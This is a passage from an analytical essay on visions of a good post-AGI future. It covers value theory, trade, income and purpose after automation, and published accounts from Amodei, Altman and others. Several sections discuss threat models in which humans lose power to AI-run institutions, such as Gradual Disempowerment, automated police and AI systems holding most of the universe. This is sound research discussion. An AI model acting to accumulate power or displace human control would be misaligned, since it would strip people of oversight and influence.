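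Counting good and bad things separately makes people extremely fussy about bad things. Suppose one star system's worth of resources is enough to get halfway to the limit, as a common-sense utopia around one star would. A civilisation spread across $10^{22}$ stars would then lose half of all possible value if it used just one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources for something bad. The same share of today's global wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. Many people also think there is no limit to how bad suffering can get, which would make them fussier still.

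Counting jointly gives an easygoing view, but it has strange consequences of its own. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancelled out a million galaxies of misery, the universe would be no better than extinction, yet adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would make it mostly great. And if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, a small chance of a very bad one could outweigh a large chance of something wonderful, so people who hold the view might have to favour extinction.

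Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. The consequences they point to are serious, but fussy views have consequences about as hard to accept. Someone can reasonably remain easygoing if they can't believe that four millionths of a cent could ruin half the universe, or that a 0.001% chance could be better than a guaranteed utopia.

The argument also covers only views that can rank every pair of prospects, which *No Easy Eutopia* calls "a very substantive assumption" in a footnote. Most people probably have no such ranking, as Forethought admits in a footnote to its other essay. That essay also gives the example of someone who would be satisfied if their friends and family lived good lives and the rest of the future wasn't terrible. That person could easily get what they hoped for. So could many people who take a person-affecting view, since an empty galaxy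 needn't be a loss to anyone now alive.

### What if nobody knows which view is right?

One could try averaging the views. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone equally confident in three views, which give common-sense utopia values of 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia is just good enough to count as mostly great.

This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that can't be right. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that sets no upper limit on value, this meant the best possible future was vastly better than previously thought. If its value still counted as 1, every ordinary choice would have less than a billionth of its former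 importance on that view. People would then have to almost ignore the view just because the universe turned out to be bigger.

Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give more influence to views that set no upper limit on value, but these methods produce conflicting results. They compared a safe option with a bold one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the safe option. One of their preferred methods also narrowly favours it, but another strongly favours the bold option, so the calculation doesn't settle which to choose.

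### Does a low score mean a bad world?

Moorhouse has warned that the scores can mislead. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, he said that a future with 0.00001 of the best possible value could be vastly better than the world today, even though it sounds barren. Its joy, freedom and discoveries would be real, and could greatly exceed everything good that people have experienced so far.

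A future's score can also fall without anyone being worse off. When the known universe grew more than a billionfold, the score of a common-sense utopia fell by the same factor on a linear view, though life in it would be the same. So a low score is a poor reason to prefer ordinary life without advanced AI, especially since ordinary life would score even lower on most of these views. The forum author who wanted a promising future would presumably be very happy with a common-sense utopia.

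The scores matter more for setting priorities. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will have 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would then add 2% of the best feasible value ($20\% \times 10\%$). Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 72% ($80\% \times 90\%$), or 36 times as much. But an easygoing person might expect a future in which humanity survives to reach 80% of the best feasible value, and then each change would add 16%. MacAskill also isn't confident that improving the future should come first, because progress on that may be much harder.

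### Hitting a small target

People can hit a very small target if they aim at it. Forethought notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

In the most hopeful case, nearly everyone with power would eventually agree on what is good and want to bring it about, perhaps with help from superintelligent advisers. Some people who read early drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* expected even a global dictator to come to want what is good after enough reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may seem so alien that people ignore them or prefer not to learn them. If no such truths exist, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones.

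Better advice might not change this, because people could choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do now. Greater wealth wouldn't necessarily make people more generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. A multimillionaire who loves Roman coins could buy most of the ones that show Julius Caesar, despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most current owners care about them less. Similarly, people who wanted a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who wanted as much total wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they hoped for. A minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them better, if doing so was cheap. With trade, it might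 be enough for a small fraction of people to aim at the right thing.

Trade helps much less when everyone wants as many galaxies as possible for a different purpose. Threats could also do terrible damage. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who did care handed over their resources. Suppose people used 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. If good and bad things count equally, the future would lose only about two percentage points of its value. If bad things count 100 times as much, the bad 1% would outweigh the good 99%, and the future would be worse than extinction.

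Trade also requires power to be widely shared. If only a few people held power, perhaps none of them would have the right values. Even in a democracy, a majority could ban what a minority valued most.

People sometimes do good without aiming to, as when Adam Smith's butcher and baker provide dinner to earn a living. But self-interest gives no one a reason to create happy people who will never benefit them, or to free digital servants whose work benefits them.

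In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought's essay reports that some of these arguments moved him to nearly 10%, and he settled on 5–10% after studying them further. These numbers are his personal judgement and assume a narrow target, so an easygoing person has no reason to adopt them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* agreed that the island was small but thought people should concentrate on improving the ship. The reader argued that they will probably miss the island anyway, and that a better ship would at least carry them to better parts of the sea. MacAskill's own position is similar. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit to any particular vision now, and he would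 rather help society reach "viatopia", a state from which it could find its own way to a near-best future.

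## What would replace work as a source of income, power and purpose?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia whose people are free and wonderfully happy, but they leave open what those people live on, why anyone powerful has to listen to them, and what gives them a sense of purpose. Most adults now rely on work for much of all three. A job pays them, makes them useful to employers and governments that might otherwise ignore them, and gives them something to do each day. If AI did nearly all the work, people would need other sources of income, power and purpose, and one replacement might not provide all three. For example, a government could support people generously without giving them any say in how it was run, and people with plenty of money and a vote could still feel useless.

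### Ten times the output and lower wages

Income is, in theory, the easiest of these to replace. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of goods and services a year, workers earn 60 and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software and so on) receive 40. If AI then raises output to 1,000 but cuts the workers' share to 5%, workers earn 50, less than before, while owners receive 950.

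A 10% levy on capital income would raise 95. If the government paid it all to workers, they would have 145, more than twice what they started with. Owners would keep 855, about 21 times what they started with. A levy of just over 1% would bring workers back to 60.

Collecting the money is the hard part. If owners could hide 90% of their income or move it abroad, the levy would raise only 9.5, and workers would end up with 59.5, slightly less than they had before AI. Also, if most AI companies operated from one or two countries, workers elsewhere could lose their wages without their own governments gaining any new capital income to tax.

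Labour's share might not fall this far. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defends markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, gives several reasons people might still earn good wages. Some customers will prefer a human worker, and may pay more for one as they get richer. If AI systems need help with something only people can do, that help could become extremely valuable, though companies would then try harder to automate it.

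People could earn good wages even if AI were better than them at everything. Suppose an hour of AI time earns $1,000 in drug research, and a person needs ten hours for an office task that AI could finish in one. Giving the task to the person frees an hour of AI time worth $1,000, so the AI's owner could pay the person up to $100 an hour. But this works only while AI time is scarce. If the owner can start another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, the person's work is worth at most ten cents an hour. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages could fall for this kind of reason, and warn that wages could also fall if AI and people compete for the same scarce resources, such as energy. In that case, even the 145 units in the example might buy less food and housing than 60 units once did.

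Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is much less hopeful about wages. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he argues that as technology approaches its limits, biological humans will be wildly uncompetitive at nearly all kinds of work. He doesn't think a widespread preference for human priests and poets would change this, because the people who want them would still need money to pay them. The job losses so far, mainly among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, are too small to show who is right.

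### Why governments need their citizens

A levy also needs a government willing to collect it and share it out. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this willingness could fade, because states and companies serve people partly out of need. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it. A company needs staff, and customers with wages to spend. People can therefore put pressure on both by striking, resigning, emigrating or shopping elsewhere. If AI could do the work, these threats would lose much of their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would lose little revenue if its citizens stopped working.

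This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Companies that replace expensive staff with AI grow faster than companies that don't, and governments that automate their offices save money. Each loss of influence then makes others more likely. People with less economic power find it harder to win political arguments, and large amounts of AI-made news, entertainment and companionship could make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another until people can no longer reverse them. Alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. In the worst case people would die out, since they need a lot of land, energy and food, and nobody with power would have a reason to set these aside for them. *Position*, a version of the paper for a 2025 machine-learning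 conference, says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical argument for the thesis in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He thinks democracy spread because of competitive pressure rather than moral enlightenment, since countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AI did the work and the fighting, those countries would lose that advantage.

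Governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners and compete for their votes, even though pensioners produce little. This suggests that people can keep their influence after they stop being useful. But most pensioners earned their claims by working, and they live among relatives who still work. No country has yet had to decide how to treat its citizens when nearly all of them produced little.

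People could start to lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If the people in these teams let their assistants shape the values in what they write or decide, and the teams still outperform people working alone, important work could come to reflect human values less, even while people are officially doing it. The study did not measure this, but people could start checking the prediction now, unlike many claims about the far future.

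### A workshop on life after AGI

In July 2025, Duvenaud, Kulveit, Douglas and Nora Ammann held a workshop called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria. The title refers to stable arrangements a society could settle into once AGI exists, so the workshop was similar to the forum author's search, but carried out by experts.

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how competition can erode welfare. Schaeffer (2025) outlines the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other societies, so over time competition selects some institutions over others. If a new technology gives an advantage to institutions that treat people badly, those institutions can spread, even if the technology itself seems harmless.

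Schaeffer, who attended the talk, couldn't tell whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The steps do sound like platitudes, but they lead to a conclusion that is far from obvious, which is that a country could lose its welfare state even if nobody there wants that. Suppose one country spends a tenth of its income on pensions and its rival spends the same amount on military AI. If the AI is decisive in war, the first country may have to cut its pensions or risk defeat, even if its voters oppose the cuts.

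In the next talk, Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied using evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive repeated competition. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he argued that an equilibrium that preserves citizens' welfare can exist under some conditions, such as when only two states compete.

Deterrence is one way such an equilibrium could work. If two rival states both cut pensions to pay for weapons, neither gains on the other and both populations are worse off. Each state can watch its rival and threaten to match any cut, so neither has much reason to cut first. With twenty states, monitoring would be harder, and a single defector could restart the race. The threat would also fail if one state could use AI to win a decisive lead before its rival reacted. Even when a good equilibrium exists,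 two states may fail to reach it. Patell's result therefore counters the claim that competition must always erode welfare, but MacInnes claimed only that strong enough competition can.

In his talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive even if people kept control of their AI systems. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the things those values protect. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' love directs it. Similarly, people might be useless as workers and still have AI systems to earn money, fight wars and provide protection for them. Carlsmith calls this vision weird and problematic, but his question would remain even if it worked.

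Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding waste like that of an arms race, where everyone would rather have fewer weapons and so has a reason to look for an agreement. He is more worried about competitors who don't want an agreement. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people can usually copy the methods of a rival who wants to fill it with paper clips, because both need to gather resources first. But what Carlsmith calls a "locust" wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would be slower, and couldn't offer the locust anything to make it stop. People with good values may also be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or have to protect frail human bodies.

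The usual answer is to limit competition, for example by banning the creation of locusts or restricting military growth and the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening as well, because an authority strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere could become a tyrant or stop all progress. He still thinks the best futures would need many such limits. He adds that a world of locusts might have some value, because they would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that intelligent is conscious.

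Richard Ngo assumed that power would be unequal and asked how the weak could still live well. He suggested "healthy asymmetric" relationships, like those between parents and children. But most parents love their children without any incentive, and children usually grow up to be their parents' equals. According to Schaeffer's notes, when someone asked how to get such love and care started, Ngo replied that there was lots of work to do.

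After hearing all the talks, Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that he thought no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". As far as he could see, the best plan was still more or less to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights held. He worried that the workshop would make people think experts were calmly handling the situation. Duvenaud helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so he may be harder to satisfy than most, and most of the talks lasted less than ten minutes, which is too little time to describe a civilisation. Even so, it is significant that a workshop of people who study the question did no better than the forum author.

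### Could voters keep control?

Goldstein and Salib think this pessimism leaves out how democracies respond to trouble. If AI took most people's jobs, rather than a small minority's, most people would vote for redistribution because they don't want to starve. They would then have money to spend, so companies would keep making what people wanted, even if AI did the work.

Goldstein and Salib also reject Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil. A Gulf monarchy can ignore its citizens because it owns the oil and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. Citizens could put pressure on it by withholding capital, much as they can today by withholding labour.

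This reply helps ordinary people only if they are among the owners. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics could differ greatly depending on whether one government owns the only AGI, a few companies compete fiercely, cheap models are widely owned, or AI systems own themselves. They criticize Kulveit and colleagues for saying little about which of these to expect. They add that redistribution would spread ownership, because people could invest the money they received.

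They don't think narrow ownership would necessarily be fatal either. In a democracy, a leader has to please a majority to stay in office. If one private company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to seize it or tax it heavily, and the owners would have too few votes to stop them. Norway has great oil wealth, but its government remains responsive because it needs votes to govern and needs private companies to help extract the oil.

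All of these replies only work if whoever wins an election gets to govern. Today, a president who wants to ignore a defeat needs police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and many would refuse. A president with automated police would need fewer people to agree, and a government might be unable to seize a company whose AI ran the police. Norway's government is rich in resources and still listens to its citizens, which is encouraging, but Norway had a strong democracy long before it found oil.

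Goldstein and Salib partly address this with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites gave poor people the vote. When a revolution threatens, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the promise believable because the vote is hard to take back. The theory is a problem for optimists, since surveillance and automated force might remove the threat of revolution. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology might also give ordinary citizens more powerful weapons, and that AI agents with goals of their own might demand redistribution too. Neither possibility is very comforting, because people would keep their incomes either by threatening one another with those weapons or by relying on AI agents to share what the agents won for themselves.

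*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical online reply, asks why people couldn't deal with such problems as they emerged. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make better decisions and give people more effective control over their situation. This is reasonable as long as people can take the decisions back, just as a client can fire an excellent accountant. Mass unemployment would be obvious, and voters would probably act on it while their votes still counted. But they might not notice that officials had stopped overruling the AI's recommendations until it was hard to reverse.

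The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though people have often resisted new technologies or changed how they were used. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could.

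Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough has arrived. His argument is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness, though his historical examples can't show that resistance would succeed. He doesn't describe a happier outcome either. If he is right, the years before AGI could include serious conflict over who controls it, and people would still have to reach some agreement afterwards.

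### Nothing to do for ever and ever

Even people with a secure income and political power would have to find something to do. John Maynard Keynes worried about this in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that, without major wars or rapid population growth, living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought people would still need some work to feel contented, and suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

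Keynes looked ahead to an age of leisure with dread, because evolution and habit had prepared people to struggle for a living rather than to enjoy life. He quoted the epitaph of a cleaning woman who looked forward to doing nothing "for ever and ever", and said that heaven would be tolerable only for those who could join in the singing. He also thought that the rich of his own day, who already had leisure, had mostly used it badly.

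Britain's income per head has risen more than fourfold since then, but most full-time employees still work more than twice Keynes's fifteen hours, so people have had little practice at the life he described. Keynes may have given one reason in the essay. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from the need to feel superior to their neighbours, and he suspected that the second kind had no limit. People could also choose to work the extra hours because somebody still wanted to pay them, and they might lose that choice after AGI.

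Eliezer Yudkowsky took up the problem in his Fun Theory essays, a series he completed in 2009. He thinks that a good future would remove pain and drudgery but keep challenges. In his view, a life without difficulty would be no more fun than a video game won by pressing one button. He thinks people should face harder and more varied problems as they become more capable, so that they keep learning instead of repeating themselves.

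He also wants people to shape their own lives. He dislikes the arrangement in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where vastly superior machine Minds make the important decisions and humans have only minor roles. He would prefer an AI that changed the background rules of life, a bit like new laws of nature, and left people to solve their own problems within them. He suggests that people would be happier in smaller communities, where they didn't have to compare themselves with the best in the world.

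These are sensible rules for designing a life, but it is hard to see how a whole society would follow them. A climber may be glad that no helicopter will take her to the summit, but a mother whose child is ill will demand that the AI cure him. Somebody would have to decide which difficulties to keep, and people who disagreed might resent being made to struggle for their own good.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

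Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that humanity has already solved its technical and political problems, and asks what would be left to do. He distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still exercise, garden, learn the piano and raise their children, as many retired people do now.

In deep redundancy, people lose the practical reasons for these activities as well. A drug could provide all the benefits of exercise. An AI that knew someone's taste perfectly would choose better clothes than they would. A change to the brain could teach them the piano in an afternoon, and a robot might be a more patient parent. People could still go running or practise scales, but they would know they didn't need to. Most discussion of automation covers only shallow redundancy and asks how people would use their free time, but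 Bostrom points out that free time is full of useful effort too.

He then looks for things that could still make life worthwhile. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty or understanding, and do things for their own sake, such as dancing. They could also adopt artificial purposes. The quickest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there, but a golfer who decides to use only clubs has a reason to practise her swing. People could also have purposes that come from their ties to other people and to their culture.

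Pleasure might stop people from minding that they had no purpose, but it wouldn't give them one. Games provide a purpose for as long as players take the rules seriously. Social ties look more promising because they can make a particular person irreplaceable. If a woman wants her brother at her wedding, a robot can't go in his place. Someone who promises to tend a grave can keep the promise only by going themselves. This source of purpose survives even if machines make human effort unnecessary outside work as well, as long as other people go on wanting the real person, though cheap, attentive AI companions could weaken that desire.

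### People who already live without work

Studies of unemployed people, pensioners and lottery winners give some idea of what happens when work disappears. Of the three groups, the unemployed fare worst. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families lived on benefits. The villagers had far more time to read, but library loans fell by about half in two years. Many men struggled to say how they had spent the day. Jahoda later argued that, besides a wage, a job provides a daily structure, contact with people outside the family, shared goals, a place in society and regular activity.

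Paul and Moser's *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, unemployed people were about half a standard deviation more distressed than employed people (d = 0.51), so the typical unemployed person was more distressed than roughly 70% of the employed. About 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The studies that followed people over time, and studies of factory closures, suggest that unemployment causes much of this distress, although distressed people are also slightly more likely to lose their jobs.

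Poverty explains only part of it. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. One group got paid work, another got the same amount of money without work, and a third got neither. Work improved wellbeing much more than money alone, and 66% of those with work were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is unusually strong evidence that money can't replace everything a job provides. But people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, and usually can't leave to find it. A rich society without necessary work could offer people many other things to do, such as education, sports clubs and travel.

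Shame may account for some of the harm. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Andrew Clark, 2003) followed British households and found that unemployment hurt people less when their partner or many people in their region were also out of work. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days had changed little, but they no longer had to think of themselves as people who should be working. People who retired from a job reported no such gain. If AI took nearly everyone's job, nobody would have to feel like a failure for not having one, so today's figures probably overstate this part of the harm. But the relief may be limited, because most of Marienthal was unemployed together and the village still sank into apathy.

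Studies disagree about whether retirement shortens or lengthens people's lives. *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (Fitzpatrick and Moore, 2018) compared Americans just below and just above 62, the age at which they can first claim a state pension, and found that deaths among men rose by about 2% after that birthday. But Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2017) studied a temporary rule that let some Dutch civil servants retire early, and found that early retirement cut men's risk of dying within five years by between two and three percentage points. The effect probably depends on what people retire from, whether they chose to, and what they do next. Most pensioners manage without necessary work, but they first had decades to build friendships, skills and a reputation, which a twenty-year-old whose work was never needed would not have had.

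Lottery winners can choose whether to keep working. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) studied Massachusetts winners who were paid in yearly instalments, much like payments from a levy. On average, winners cut their earnings by only about 11 cents for every dollar of yearly prize money, so most kept working. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after they had won and found that larger prizes had made them more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000. This gain showed no sign of fading, but the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. Unearned money evidently doesn't ruin most people, but these winners lived among people who still worked, and most of them kept a job that somebody needed them to do.

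## What do the published accounts of a good AI future specify, and what do they omit?

People without necessary work could live more like lottery winners or more like the unemployed of Marienthal, depending on the society around them, so a useful account of a good future has to describe that society. Six questions cover most of what the forum author wanted to know: what an ordinary day is like, who holds power, how people share the wealth, how they treat AI systems, how the world gets there, and how likely the account's writer thinks this future is.

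Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has written the fullest accounts from an AI developer. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, assuming everything goes right. In 2026 he added *The Adolescence of Technology*, about the dangers on the way, and *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about what governments should do. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published a much shorter account, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025.

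*AI 2027* (2025), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a race to superintelligence with two endings, and people survive in the one called "slowdown". Existential Hope, a programme of the Foresight Institute, has sketched one pathway that relies on AI tools instead of AGI and another on decentralised technology for defence. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a contest for descriptions of a hopeful 2045. Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder's essay *Positive visions for AI* (2024) describes what AI could do for people, from paperwork to science.

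Other proposals describe how a whole civilisation could be arranged. Some writers expect abundance to make cooperation more rewarding than conflict. Others hope humanity could negotiate a share of the universe with its AI successors. Stratified Utopia proposes devoting resources near Earth to ordinary human values and distant resources to values for which more is always better.

| Account | A day | Power | Wealth | AI systems | Path | Likelihood |
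|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Good health, hobbies, friends, hard projects | Democracies, with checks on states and companies | Perhaps a basic income; long run unknown | No answer | Safety tests, chip controls, a growing coalition | Hopeful; unsure it is realistic |
| Altman | Families, games, lakes; some people "plug in" | Nobody too dominant | Cheap AI for all; new policies later | No answer | Solve alignment, then spread access | Expects a manageable change; no figure |
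| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Luxury and little real work | A small committee | Basic income, vast inequality | Obedient servants | A detailed story | No figure |
| Tool AI | Familiar work, better tools | People and their institutions | Mostly open | Tools by design | Hold back from AGI | No figure |
| Decentralised defence | Differs between communities | Many groups | Mostly open | Mostly open | Build defences first | No figure |
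| 2045 contest | Entrants wrote stories about it | A balance between the US, EU and China | Up to each entrant | Up to each entrant | A timeline from 2022 | Entries had to be plausible |
| Laine and Hinder | No chores; art, company, contests | Open | Basic income | Assistants and tutors | Open | No figure |
| Abundance and cooperation | Open | Many groups, none able to dominate | More for all; starting shares open | Negotiators for people | Bargaining tools and defences | No figure |
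| Negotiated share | Life inside a human territory | AI systems hold the rest | A fixed share for humanity | Parties to a treaty | A deal while people have leverage | No figure |
| Stratified Utopia | Recognisably human near Earth | Open | Divided by distance from Earth | Open | Open | No figure |

### What the developers promise

The powerful AI that Amodei describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work 10 to 100 times faster than a person and run as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His central prediction is that it would make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

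Amodei supports this claim with the history of biology. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new technique such as the gene editor CRISPR, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

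Drug trials are the obvious obstacle to Amodei's timetable. He replies that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines in nine months, and he assumes about a year for a drug that works very well. But in his June 2026 essay, he puts the usual time at seven to eight years and warns that a surge of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm the approval system unless regulators change their rules. Better AI therefore supplies the drugs his timetable needs, but not the political reform it also requires.

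If all this happened, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness, and cut both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more. The human lifespan would double to about 150 years. Some of these predictions go beyond the trends Amodei cites for them. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that pace would cut them by 87% ($1-0.98^{100}$), and a 95% cut would take about 148 years. Life expectancy did nearly double in the twentieth century, but mainly because fewer children died, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would take different methods.

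His figures for poor countries are less reliable. In his "dream scenario", the developing world grows by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years and much of the rest of the developing world above the current US level. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income per head would rise from $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would reach roughly China's level only at the end of the period. If the population also grew by 2.5% a year, which this calculation ignores, income per head after ten years would be only about $9,700. A country would also need to start at about $12,000 per head to reach the US level of $75,000 in a decade, and most developing countries are well below that.

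Amodei becomes less confident as he moves from technology to politics. He is optimistic about medicine and hopeful about growth, but he sees no strong reason to think AI favours peace or democracy, and calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". He wrote in 2024 that he didn't know whether the world he described was realistic, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he remains optimistic that people will get through the transition. He claims only that the future he describes is promising and possible, whereas the forum author wanted one that was also likely.

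Unlike Amodei, who gives quantities, Altman gives dates. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He expects intelligence and energy to become hugely abundant in the 2030s, and thinks that by 2035 people might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people could theoretically have anything else, but good governance covers most of what people have argued about in politics for centuries.

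In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Altman does acknowledge the problem, saying that people must solve alignment before they spread superintelligence widely. But he defines alignment as getting AI to pursue what people "collectively really want over the long-term", which somebody would still have to find out.

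Altman has said little more about the future he is working toward. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that, for the first time in over a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. The remark doesn't describe a society, and he may have meant his own next project.

### Swimming, video games and Burning Man

The two chief executives describe days that would be familiar to people today. Altman expects people in the 2030s to love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Amodei mentions video games, swimming, walks and talking to friends, all of which he already enjoys, and he thinks people could also spend years on a very difficult project. He doubts they would mind that an AI could do it better, because most people aren't the best in the world at anything and it doesn't seem to bother them.

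This is a good answer to the worry about being second best, but a weaker one to the worry about being unnecessary, because patients need a mediocre doctor only when better ones are busy. Amodei's separate reply, that people find meaning mainly in their relationships, is more convincing.

Laine and Hinder describe everyday life in more detail. AI does people's taxes and returns their parcels, and robots wash the dishes. Personal tutors help everyone learn. People paint for the pleasure of it, as children do, and invent contests like the Olympics to challenge one another. As evidence that people can live well this way, Laine and Hinder cite the leisured classes of early modern France and Victorian Britain, rich startup founders around San Francisco, and Burning Man, a week-long festival in the desert.

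Groups such as Victorian gentlemen and people at Burning Man show that free time can produce art, science and good company. But the gentlemen also ranked above most people, which not everyone can do. People at Burning Man bring a week's supplies and then go home, often to jobs. Laine and Hinder admit that rich people with nothing to worry about can be ruthless about status, and they accept that "a good future will be shallower, in a sense", because adversity gives people some of their deepest purposes. They think the reduction in suffering is worth that loss of depth.

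One reader complained that the essay was too tame, because he thought a typical good outcome would have everyone living in simulations, with experiences that are hard to imagine now. One of the two writers replied that progress would probably pass through many intermediate steps, which are worth describing even if they go by quickly. Amodei also keeps his account tame on purpose. He thinks copying a human mind into software is almost certainly possible in principle, but leaves it out because it probably won't happen within the ten years he covers. This restraint makes both accounts more plausible and easier to like. But because they cover only the first few years of change and stop before the world settles down, they give little sense of a typical day in 2050.

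In both chief executives' accounts, people could still live ordinary lives, at least in principle. Altman expects many to go on living in much the same way. Amodei worries that people who refuse AI's benefits could fall further and further behind and become an underclass, partly because they would also be refusing help with their decisions. He calls this "the opt-out problem". He thinks it would be wrong to force them to accept the benefits, and hopes that most will eventually do so, as people usually have with new technology.

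### Who gives the orders and who gets paid?

In 2024 Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get powerful AI first, keep advanced chips from its rivals and gain clear military superiority. It would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its opponents were better off joining. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies stayed ahead permanently.

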